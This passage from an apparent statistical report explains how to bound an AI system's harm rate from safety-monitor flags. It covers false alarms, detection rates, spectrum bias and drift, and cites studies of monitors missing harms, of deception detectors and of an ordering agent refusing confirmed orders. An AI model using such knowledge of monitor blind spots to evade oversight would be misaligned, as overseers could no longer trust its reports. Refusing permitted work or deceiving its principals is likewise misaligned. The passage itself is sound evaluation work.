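With m = 10,000, this limit is 1.645 × √(0.0003/10,000)/0.7997, or 3.6 harms per 10,000. Checking a billion live outputs would not lower it. A system whose harm rate is exactly at the limit would pass the detection threshold only about half the time, so reliable detection needs a higher harm rate.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is too optimistic with only 3 false alarms. An exact calculation finds how high the flagged share must be before 3 or fewer false alarms in the calibration set would be surprising. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.75, so the live flagged share has to reach 7.75 in 10,000. If the true false-alarm rate is 3 in 10,000, the harm rate must be 5.9 in 10,000 for the flagged share to get that high.

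| Harmless calibration outputs | False alarms among them | Limit from the formula, harms per 10,000 | Exact limit, harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Halving the limit takes about four times as many calibration outputs. To detect 1 harm per 10,000, an operator would need roughly 127,000 harmless outputs according to the formula, and somewhat more according to the exact calculation. A monitor with a quarter of the false alarms and the same detection rate would also halve the limit from the formula, without extra labels.

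### The interval for language-model judges

AI researchers face the same problem when a language model grades another model's answers and people label only a small sample. Lee and colleagues start from the Rogan–Gladen correction, with estimates in place of the true error rates:

π̂ = (p̂ − f̂) / (t̂ − f̂),

where p̂ is the flagged share of live outputs, f̂ is the flagged share of harmless calibration outputs, and t̂ is the flagged share of harmful ones. (Their paper estimates the share of correct answers, but the formula works for any yes-or-no label.)

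For the interval they use a method that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimating how common a disease is. It slightly adjusts each share so that small counts don't produce rates of exactly zero. If the monitor flags y of m harmless outputs and c of k harmful ones, the adjusted rates are

f̃ = (y + 1)/(m + 2), t̃ = (c + 1)/(k + 2) and p̃ = (n + z²/2)/(N + z²).

Putting these into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an adjusted harm rate π̃. The interval is then

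π̃ + d ± z √[p̃(1 − p̃)/(N + z²) + (1 − π̃)² f̃(1 − f̃)/(m + 2) + π̃² t̃(1 − t̃)/(k + 2)] / (t̃ − f̃).

The three terms under the root come from the live batch, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The last is small when harm is rare, because it is multiplied by π̃². The remaining term,

d = 2z² [π̃ t̃(1 − t̃)/(k + 2) − (1 − π̃) f̃(1 − f̃)/(m + 2)],

is a small shift of the centre. Any end that falls outside the range from 0 to 1 is moved to the nearest limit.

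Suppose the monitor raises 10 live flags and 3 false alarms, and catches 80 of 100 known harmful outputs. The 90% interval is 1.2 to 17.5 harms per 10,000, close to the profile likelihood interval of 1.6 to 17.0.

Lee and colleagues did not test the interval at rare-harm rates. Their simulations used judges with false-alarm rates of 10% or 30%, and true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the 95% intervals had close to their stated coverage. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the models' win rates were between 21% and 85%.

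In the running example, with 10,000 live and 10,000 harmless calibration outputs, summing over all pairs of counts shows that the 90% interval contains the true harm rate 96.6% of the time when the system is harmless. At 5 harms per 10,000, coverage is about 93% if the monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful calibration outputs. Adding one to the number of false alarms helps because it stops the operator from treating a calibration set without false alarms as proof that f is zero.

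Moving the interval's negative ends to zero creates a different problem. If the live batch has no flags and the calibration set has 5 or more false alarms, the whole 90% interval lies below zero, and Lee and colleagues' published code returns an interval from 0 to 0. This looks like a finding that the system never causes harm, but it is equivalent to an empty interval. It happens in about 0.9% of cases when the system is harmless and b is 3. An operator who gets this result should report the two counts and use another method.

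#### Where to spend the labels

The two error rates need separate calibration outputs, and Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget between them. In this report's terms, the ratio of harmless to harmful calibration outputs should be about

(1/p̃ − 1) × √[f̃/(1 − t̃)].

In the running example, with 7 flags per 10,000 outputs, the rule suggests labelling about 55 harmless outputs for each harmful one. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, but here the monitor misses 20% of harms, and false alarms make up a large part of the flags. Minimising the variance directly at 5 harms per 10,000 outputs gives a ratio of about 87 to 1. Either way, nearly all the labels should go to harmless outputs.

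Their procedure estimates the error rates for this rule from a pilot sample, and they suggest 10 outputs of each kind. That is too few when false alarms are rare, because ten harmless outputs would almost certainly produce no flags. The adjustment would then give an estimated false-alarm rate of 1/12, or 8%, and the rule would recommend more than 800 harmless outputs for each harmful one. An operator with a rough idea of f from earlier use should start from that instead.

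Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased when the calibration set and live traffic contain different shares of harmful outputs, provided that the monitor's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs are the same in both. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Several rival estimators became biased, including the one used in prediction-powered inference, but theirs did not. When harms are rare, an operator can therefore collect 100 harmful outputs deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. The result doesn't hold if the harmless calibration outputs are easier to classify than those in live traffic.

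#### When the labels are worth more than the monitor

The labels could also be used to estimate the harm rate directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses, assuming a random sample of m labelled outputs and unlimited live outputs. For rare harm, direct labelling has a variance of about π/m, and the corrected monitor has one of about [f + πt(1 − t)]/[m(t − f)²]. Setting these equal and solving for π gives

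π = f / [(t − f)² − t(1 − t)],

which is 6.3 per 10,000 in the running example. Below that rate, labelling a random sample by hand is more precise than using the same sample to correct the monitor. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena beat direct labelling either, although one did on an easier benchmark. The monitor's advantage returns if the operator already has a large stock of outputs known to be harmless, since the comparison counts only the m labels in the random sample.

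### A pass threshold that allows for calibration error

Sometimes an operator only needs to decide whether the harm rate is below an acceptable maximum, h. *Noisy but Valid* converts this into a limit on the flagged share. A system with a harm rate of exactly h would have an expected flagged share of

a = f̂ + (t̂ − f̂)h.

The test lowers this limit to allow for chance variation in the live batch and in both estimated error rates. For a 5% risk of passing a system whose harm rate is too high, the system passes if its flagged share is below

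a − 1.645 √[a(1 − a)/N + h² t̂(1 − t̂)/k + (1 − h)² f̂(1 − f̂)/m].

Suppose the maximum is 10 harms per 10,000 and the monitor again flagged 3 of 10,000 harmless calibration outputs and 80 of 100 harmful ones. A system at the maximum would average 11.0 flags. The square root is 3.8 flags, so a system passes only with fewer than 4.8 flags, which means 4 or fewer. If the operator knew the error rates exactly, 5 flags would also pass.

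Feng, Shen and colleagues, who developed the test, call the resulting loss of power the "Oracle Gap". In the example, a harmless system would pass 92% of the time if the operator knew the error rates, but only 82% of the time if the operator estimated f from a new calibration set. If the maximum were a stricter 3 harms per 10,000, it would pass only 11% of the time, because even 2 live flags are usually too many.

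The paper describes its control of the 5% risk as a finite-sample guarantee, but its theorem allows an additional error of unstated size that shrinks as the samples grow. Its synthetic tests used a maximum acceptable failure rate of 25%, true failure rates from 1% to 50%, and 100 human labels. Its experiments on real data varied the maximum from 1% to 99%, but did not test failure rates of a few in 10,000. The authors caution that the normal approximation may lose precision for rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

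In the running example, the approximation is conservative. A system with exactly 10 harms per 10,000 would pass about 2.7% of the time, if the estimated detection rate is correct. The approximation may not be conservative for other monitors, so an operator using a different one should repeat the calculation.

Overestimating the false-alarm rate lowers the coverage of Feldman-Cousins intervals, and it can also make this test pass an unsafe system. In one of the paper's examples, a toxicity classifier was wrong 41% of the time, against a permitted maximum of 30%. In a calibration sample of 25 tweets, the judge wrongly objected to 9 of the classifier's 17 correct answers. This gave an estimated false-alarm rate of 53%, and the test passed the classifier. In another sample of 25 tweets, the same judge raised no false alarms, and the test gave the right answer.

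An operator who is sure that f lies below some value can use that limit to rule out extreme estimates. The paper finds that this makes the test more powerful, especially with few labels, but an incorrect limit can make it unsafe.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. In the first version of *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), the team adjusted for the test's errors, weighted the sample to match the county's population, and estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. Those figures implied that the disease was far less deadly than it had seemed.

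The false-positive rate came from 401 blood samples known to contain no antibodies, 2 of which had tested positive. That is 0.5%, but its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the test would give about 60 positive results among 3,330 people even if none had been infected, more than the 50 the researchers found.

The binomial test leads to the same conclusion. If nobody in the survey had been infected, each of the 52 positive results would have had a 3,330/3,731 chance of coming from the survey, and the probability of 50 or more coming from it would be about 0.07. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so false positives could account for the whole finding. An analyst who treated the 0.5% false-positive rate as exact would have expected 17 false positives and put the probability of 50 or more at less than one in ten billion.

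In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the survey, treating both error rates as unknown. They concluded that the intervals were too wide to evaluate the survey's claims about unreported infections. The county had about 1,000 confirmed cases, so some people had certainly been infected, but the survey's own data could not show how many more there were.

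Bendavid and colleagues later added more samples without antibodies, bringing the total to 3,324, of which 16 tested positive. The estimated false-positive rate was still 0.5%, but it was now based on eight times as much data. With these figures, the binomial test gives a probability of about 2 in 100,000, so false positives at the pooled rate could no longer explain the result.

However, the new total combined 13 groups of samples with very different results. One group had no false positives among 1,102 samples, while another had 4 among 150. At the second group's rate, the survey would have produced about 89 false positives. Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the false-positive rate differ between groups, which widened the uncertainty again. The pooled interval for f is valid only if the same rate applies to every calibration group and to the people or outputs being tested.

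## Harms the monitor misses

The signal, μ = Nπ(t − f), depends on both the detection rate t and the harm rate π, and the count alone can't separate them. A signal of 7 could come from 8.8 harms per 10,000 outputs and a monitor that detects 80% of them, or from 722 harms per 10,000 and a monitor that detects 1%. The count has a mean of 10 in both cases. Because the flagged share is also the same, checking more live outputs wouldn't help.

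Correcting for the background therefore bounds only the harm that the monitor can detect. With 10 flags and a background of 3, the 90% Feldman-Cousins interval for the signal is 2.63 to 13.50. Without information about t, an operator can conclude only that the monitor catches roughly 2.6 to 13.5 harms per 10,000 outputs.

### Only the upper bound depends on the detection rate

Since π = μ / [N(t − f)], a lower detection rate means a higher harm rate for the same signal. If the signal lies between μ_L and μ_U, and the detection rate is at least t_L, then

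μ_L / [N(1 − f)] ≤ π ≤ μ_U / [N(t_L − f)].

The lower bound uses t = 1, the highest possible detection rate. For 10 flags, it is 2.63/9,997, or 2.6 harms per 10,000. An operator who has never tested the monitor on a harmful output can still report this figure, because misses can only make the true rate higher. Knowing that t is exactly 80% would raise the lower bound to 3.3 per 10,000.

There is no such natural limit for the upper bound, so the operator has to show that the monitor detects at least some minimum share of harmful outputs, and the bound is only as good as that minimum.

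The same reasoning applies to published figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a validation set, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones, which gives a corrected estimate of 26.5%. If the flagged share and the false-alarm rate are right, 21.5% of the skills are vulnerable if the classifier misses none, and more are if it misses some. The upper bound depends on the detection rate, which was estimated from those 63 vulnerable skills. The exact 95% lower bound on that rate is 73%, which would mean about 30% of the skills are vulnerable.

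### Combining the two bounds

Suppose the operator tests the monitor on 20 outputs known to be harmful, and it flags 16. The estimated detection rate is 80%, as in the running example, but 20 outputs are too few to estimate it precisely. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the detection rate, t, is about 0.60. With that value of t, the upper bound on the harm rate for 10 flags is 13.50 / [10,000 × (0.599 − 0.0003)], or 22.5 per 10,000. It would be 16.9 per 10,000 if the operator knew t was 80%.

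The combined interval, from 2.6 to 22.5 harms per 10,000, no longer has 90% confidence. The interval for the signal misses the true signal in up to 10% of cases, and the bound on t is too high in up to 5%. The combined interval can be wrong only if at least one of these is wrong, which happens in at most 10% + 5% = 15% of cases. It therefore has a guaranteed coverage of 85%. (If the live batch and the harmful test outputs are independent, the guarantee is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.)

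To restore 90% confidence, the operator can allow each part a 5% chance of error. Feldman and Cousins give a 95% interval of 2.25 to 14.82 for 10 flags, which becomes 2.3 to 24.8 harms per 10,000. The CLs bound for a batch with no flags changes even more, from 2.9 per 10,000 with a known detection rate to 5.0 with 95% confidence in each part.

These guarantees are conservative, because a single error often doesn't make the interval miss the true harm rate. If the true detection rate is 80% and the system causes 5 harms per 10,000, summing over all possible results shows that the interval guaranteed to contain the true harm rate at least 85% of the time contains it about 97% of the time.

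More harmful test outputs tighten the upper bound quickly at first. The table assumes that the monitor always flags 80% of them.

| Known harmful outputs | Flagged | 95% lower bound on t | Upper bound for 10 flags, harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 39.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 60% | 22.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 72% | 18.7 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 78% | 17.4 |
| t known exactly | – | 80% | 16.9 |

Physicists usually handle an uncertain detection rate less conservatively. Rolke and colleagues extend the profile likelihood to this case by treating the number of detected test events as a third count, alongside the live count and the background count. With 10 flags, a known background of 3 and 16 detections out of 20, their approach raises the upper end of the 90% interval only from 16.4 to 17.0 per 10,000. In their simulations with a detection rate of 85%, estimated from 100 test events, coverage was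 close to or above 90%.

The other approach averages over the possible detection rates. In *Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics*, an uncertainty of 25% in the detection rate and 30% in the background raises the upper limit by only about 10%. But the result depends on how the analyst ranks the counts. *Comment on "Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics"* shows that the original ranking can make the limit fall as the detection rate becomes less certain. For 2 events over a background of 6, the limit drops from 1.56 with no uncertainty to 1.45 with 40%. With a revised ranking, the limit rises to 1.61 instead.

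Both approaches give little weight to lower bounds on t because the test data make such low values unlikely. This is reasonable if the small number of test outputs is the only source of uncertainty. For a public safety claim, the separate bound on t has the advantage of guaranteed coverage, and it also lets readers who distrust the operator's figure for t substitute their own.

### Why a measured detection rate may not apply in real use

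The calculation so far assumes that the 20 test outputs are a random sample of the harms the system causes in use, but they almost never are. Operators write harmful examples themselves, take them from benchmarks or collect them from past incidents, and all three sources tend to contain harms that are easy to recognise.

Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) measured it for COVID-19 antibody tests in 856 people from a population study in Germany. The researchers compared each test with a laboratory measure of whether a person's blood could neutralise the virus. When they removed the 241 people with borderline results, the detection rates of the four main tests rose by between 2 and nearly 10 percentage points. The inflated rates closely matched those the manufacturers had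 published.

The gap can be much larger for AI monitors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, with the same intent. He then compared how often seven monitors flagged the requests that a language model refused and those that it answered. Each monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1%. For indirect wording, the four monitors that read only the text gave these results:

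| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

A refused request produces no harmful output, so only the right-hand column matters for the harm rate. A benchmark of blunt requests would suggest far better monitoring than that column shows, because Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests that the model refused.

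Karne's study shows how badly a detection rate can transfer, although its monitors check requests rather than outputs and it doesn't measure how common indirect requests are in ordinary traffic. If the monitor in the running example detected 80% of test harms but only 26% of real ones, the correct upper bound for 10 flags would be 52 harms per 10,000, not 16.9.

Estimating the monitor's detection rate from harms the operator has already discovered creates a related bias. Suppose half of a system's harms are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 25% of the subtle ones, so its true detection rate is 60%. The operator finds harms with a second system, which catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Out of every 100 harms, the second system finds 45 obvious and 5 subtle ones, and on average the monitor flags 44 of these 50. The operator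 would estimate a detection rate of 88%.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines cancer screening with two tests in series and identifies three factors that determine the bias, including the chance that both tests miss the same case. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) faced the same difficulty in evaluating a deployed mental-health AI. Psychologists reviewed conversations that an LLM judge had flagged but the safety classifier had not. This could reveal only the classifier's misses that the judge had caught, so clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations.

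Trustworthy test cases are hard to find for some harms. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an AI system's deliberate attempts to achieve something by creating false beliefs. In many existing examples, the model may just be playing a role assigned by the prompt or repeating a response it learned in training. Smith and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag such learned responses. Tests on constructed examples could therefore make a monitor look worse than it is, as well as better.

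A test set also can't include kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, likewise expects some failures to appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. A monitor may detect few or none of these failures.

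The 95% bound on t accounts only for chance, so it covers none of these problems. The operator has to choose a minimum detection rate by judgement, say so, and show how the upper bound changes with that choice. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies this approach to early COVID-19 data, using an assumed range for a test's detection rate to calculate a range for the share of people infected.

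### When the detection rate approaches the false-alarm rate

The next table gives the upper bound for 10 flags under several assumed minimums.

| Minimum detection rate | Upper bound, harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.9 |
| 60% | 22.5 |
| 10% | 135 |
| 1% | 1,392 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 (every output) |

The signal Nπ(t − f) shrinks to zero as t approaches f, whatever the harm rate. When t equals f, the monitor flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so the number of flags has the same distribution whether the system never causes harm or always does. *Noisy but Valid* excludes such judges from its test because their verdicts carry no information about the true labels. In the running example, the bound already reaches 100% when the minimum detection rate is about 0.17%, which is still above f.

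The profile likelihood has the same limitation. Rolke and colleagues simulated experiments with a poorly known detection rate. The method failed to return a limit in 0.04% of runs when the rate was five times its uncertainty, in 8% when it was three times, and in 73% when the two were equal. They recommend that an analyst who gets no limit reconsider the model of the detection rate. For a monitor, a missing limit is a sign that the operator needs better evidence of what share of harms the monitor detects.

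### A monitor that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a deployed monitor that could not detect most of the defects that mattered. They studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using simulated conversations in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

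In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the study, reviewers found problems such as items missing from the cart or wrongly added to it, and orders that the agent would not place after the customer confirmed them. Some test conversations also involved safety, such as one where a customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming an order.

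The gate missed these defects because it did not use the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 rounds in one set, but none of these notes led the gate to fail a round. Of the notes, 114 described a fault in the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice because it had no suitable category. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

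For defects in what the agent says or does, t is therefore close to f at this gate. A defective reply is no more likely to fail the gate than a good one unless it also breaks a fixed rule.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the gate reports no failures, because the estimate is then zero or negative whatever the detection rate. They write that someone given a rate of 0% "cannot bound the true rate at all without independent (human) data".

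A count of zero flags can support an upper bound on the defect rate when there is independent evidence about the detection rate. If the gate never raised false alarms and were known to catch at least 60% of defective rounds, no flags in 100 rounds would give a 90% upper bound of 3.8%. If the minimum detection rate were 4%, the bound would be about 57%. But this gate caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so the lower bound on its detection rate is zero and the upper bound on the defect rate is 100%.

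The "one in five" in the title comes mainly from another batch, in which the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. Because the sample is so small, Zhang and colleagues give a wide 95% interval for the detection rate, from 6% to 55%. The 2-in-9 figure also counts types of problem rather than defective rounds, so it can't serve as t in a correction. They use it that way anyway to illustrate the possible scale of undercounting, and a reported defect rate of 10% becomes 29% to 56%, but they describe this as an order of magnitude only.

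All the data come from one ordering agent. The simulated conversations deliberately include many difficult orders, so the gate would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic. The count of 23 comes from one analyst's review and may be too low. When two people independently labelled a separate sample of 80 rounds, one found 15 defective rounds and the other found 9, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

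## When flags cluster or the false-alarm rate drifts

A Feldman-Cousins interval is calibrated only if the monitor's false-alarm rate matches the operator's assumption and flags on different outputs are independent. Monitors in everyday use often meet neither condition. The published 90% intervals for an expected background of 3 false alarms are enough to calculate how much coverage is lost.

### When the assumed background is wrong

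Suppose the operator assumes 3 false alarms per 10,000 outputs, but the real figure is 4 or 5. If the system is harmless, the interval contains the true harm rate of zero whenever the monitor raises 5 flags or fewer. That happens in about 92% of batches if the real figure is 3, 79% if it is 4, and 62% if it is 5. In the other batches, the operator reports harm where there is none.

Overestimating the background is more dangerous than underestimating it because it makes the interval's upper end too low more often. If the real background is 1 and the signal is 3 (3.8 harms per 10,000), the upper end is below the true signal in 9.2% of batches instead of 1.7%. With a signal of 3.1, the figure rises to 22%, because the interval for 2 flags ends at 3.04 and is also too low.

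| Real background (assumed: 3) | Interval excludes zero, harmless system | Upper end too low, signal of 3 | Upper end too low, signal of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Overstating the false-alarm rate makes a system look safer than it is, because the operator subtracts false alarms that never happened. Overstating it by δ lowers the estimated harm rate by about δ/(t − f). If the operator assumes 3 false alarms per 10,000 when the real figure is 1, the estimate misses about 2.5 harms per 10,000.

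An error in f matters more as the sample grows, because the interval narrows while the error stays the same size. If the operator assumes 3 false alarms per 10,000 outputs and the real rate is 3.3, the interval from 10,000 outputs of a harmless system excludes zero 11.7% of the time, not much more than the 8.4% when the rate really is 3. With a million outputs, the operator expects 300 false alarms and gets 330 on average, and the interval excludes zero about two thirds of the time.

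An operator who knows only a range for f can take the interval's upper end from the lowest plausible background and its lower end from the highest. For 10 flags, Feldman and Cousins give a 90% interval for the signal of 4.50 to 15.50 if the background is 1, and 1.19 to 11.50 if it is 5. The combined interval, 1.19 to 15.50, has at least 90% coverage for any background from 1 to 5. That is 1.5 to 19.4 harms per 10,000, compared with 3.3 to 16.9 when the background is known to be 3.

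### How the false-alarm rate changes

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the outputs it checks, so the rate can change even if nobody changes the monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations to detect help with cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. It then flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a separate test set from the same sources, and 5.73% of harmless security questions, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At a stricter setting, it flagged 2.00% of the security questions and 0.09% of the coding sessions, a 22-fold difference.

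An operator who applied the 5% figure to those coding sessions would expect 161 false alarms and get about 18. The operator could then mistake more than 140 flags on real misuse for false alarms.

False-alarm rates can change just as much over time. *CyberCane* (2026) tested phishing filters whose thresholds allowed 1% false alarms on older email collections. On a 2025 collection, the three trained filters used for comparison flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages. Even with thresholds that had produced no false alarms on the older mail, the best of the three flagged 8.9%.

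The false-alarm rate also varies with the language of the prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, reports that its smaller model flags 4.3% of harmless English prompts, 16% of those in European languages and Hebrew, and 69% of those in Indian and Nepali languages. The English figure comes from separate benchmarks, so language may not explain the whole gap. If 1% of all-English traffic switched to Hindi and the 69% rate applied, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 4.3% to 4.9%. In 10,000 harmless prompts, that would add 64 flags, or about three standard deviations, with no change to the monitor.

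Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested how language affects monitors that classify an AI agent's next action as safe or unsafe. They translated only the user's request and kept everything else the same, including the action. False-alarm rates changed by −7.6 to +5.0 percentage points. The direction depended on the monitor, so no single adjustment could correct for translation. Rates for the leading commercial models shifted by about one point at most.

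Topics can have the same effect within one language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews an earlier test in which four hate-speech classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but wrongly flagged most harmless uses of slurs that a community had reclaimed. A news event that gets people discussing such a topic would raise f for a few days.

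The detection rate can drift as well. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes compared an LLM judge with human reviewers in ten languages. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. An operator who measured t in English and used it for other languages would get an upper bound that is too low.

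#### New versions of the monitor

If the monitor is a language model, replacing it with a newer version can greatly change its verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave two versions of Claude Opus the same 24 research papers and told both to accept about 30%. The older version accepted 92% and the newer one 12%.

A newer version of a model can be a more lenient judge than the one it replaces. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma model seemed stricter on a small test set, but the difference nearly disappeared on a larger one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. These studies concern peer review, where borderline cases are common, so rare flags may shift less. Still, they give an operator no reason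 to assume that f stays the same when the version changes.

Updating the monitored system can also change f, because the new version may phrase harmless answers in ways the monitor flags more often.

### Keeping the false-alarm rate up to date

A provider may update the model used as a judge without telling its customers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled outputs, called anchors, and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real switch between two Gemini models, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation.

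Because the anchors are fixed, they reveal nothing about changes in traffic. To detect those, the operator has to label fresh outputs from the current stream. If f differs between languages or topics, the operator can measure it separately in each group and add up the expected false alarms:

b = N₁f₁ + N₂f₂ + …

where N₁ is the current number of outputs in the first group and f₁ is its false-alarm rate. The background then follows the mix of traffic automatically, as long as the rate within each group holds steady.

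Detecting a change in how often a monitor raises rare flags takes far more anchors than detecting a change in ordinary scores. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 scoring calls before trusting a new judge. At 3 false alarms per 10,000, 200 harmless anchors would produce 0.06 flags on average, so the audit would catch only a drastic change in the false-alarm rate. Even 10,000 harmless anchors would often miss a doubling. If the operator treats 7 or more flags as a warning, a monitor whose false-alarm rate has doubled triggers it only 39% of the time, and an unchanged monitor triggers it 3% of the time. Comparing individual verdicts helps, because if a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same output, a single changed verdict proves that someone has altered the monitor.

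Frequent checks for drift raise false alarms of their own. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, studied five common drift detectors and found that a stricter threshold for each check reduces these false alarms, but often makes the detectors miss more real drift.

### Flags that arrive in groups

The Poisson model also requires independent flags. Users often repeat a prompt or retry a request that the monitor blocked, and a long conversation may return to the same sensitive subject many times. If the monitor wrongly flags one of the resulting outputs, it will probably flag the others.

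Suppose false alarms always come in threes but still average 3 per batch. The number of groups per batch then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. A batch has 5 flags or fewer only if it contains zero or one group, which has a probability of 2e⁻¹, or 74%. Coverage for a harmless system is therefore 74% instead of 92%, even though the operator's value for f is exactly right. If false alarms came in sixes with the same average, coverage would be 61%.

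Grouping also makes low counts more common. If the harms come in threes, rather than the false alarms, and the signal is 3, a batch has a 37% chance of containing no flagged harm. The upper end of the interval is then too low in 7.3% of batches instead of 1.7%.

Flags can depend strongly on a shared cause. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's 1,220 agent actions came from only 58 user instructions. Translating one of those instructions into Turkish raised the share of its actions that a monitor blocked from 12% to 92%.

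Grouping affects estimates of the false-alarm rate, f, in the same way. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested a detector on 960 windows of traffic, but these came from only 24 weeks. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 960 independent windows would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on f. If only the weeks are independent, the bound is about 12%.

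#### Counting incidents

The simplest remedy is to count incidents instead of flags. An operator might treat all the flags from one conversation, or from one user in a day, as a single incident. In the example with groups of three, the background becomes 1 incident per batch. The Feldman-Cousins interval for that background includes zero when a batch has 2 or fewer incidents, so coverage returns to 92%.

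The operator has to define an incident before looking at the flags, and then measure everything in the same unit. If that unit is a conversation, the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless conversations with at least one flag, and the result is the share of conversations, not outputs, that contain harm. f may still depend on conversation length, because longer conversations give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

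#### Measuring the extra variance

Operators who need a rate per output can count flags per day or per user over a long period and divide the variance of these counts by their mean. For days or users of similar size, the ratio is close to 1 if flags are independent, and 3 if they always come in threes. A rough correction is to divide both the count and the background by this ratio, find the interval, and multiply its ends by the ratio.

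With 9 flags, a background of 3 and a ratio of 3, the operator looks up the interval for 3 incidents over a background of 1, which is 0.10 to 6.42. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.30 to 19.26, or 0.4 to 24.1 harms per 10,000. Without the correction, the interval would be 2.4 to 15.4. The correction is exact only if all flags, on both harmful and harmless outputs, come in groups of the same size.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that doesn't require equal groups. For a count of flags, it becomes

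variance = independent variance + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s is 1 for a flagged output and 0 for any other, s̄ is the flagged share, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different outputs in the same group. If 9 flags come from three users with 3 flags each, there are 18 such pairs of flags. The variance rises from 9 to about 27, so the standard error grows from 3 flags to 5.2.

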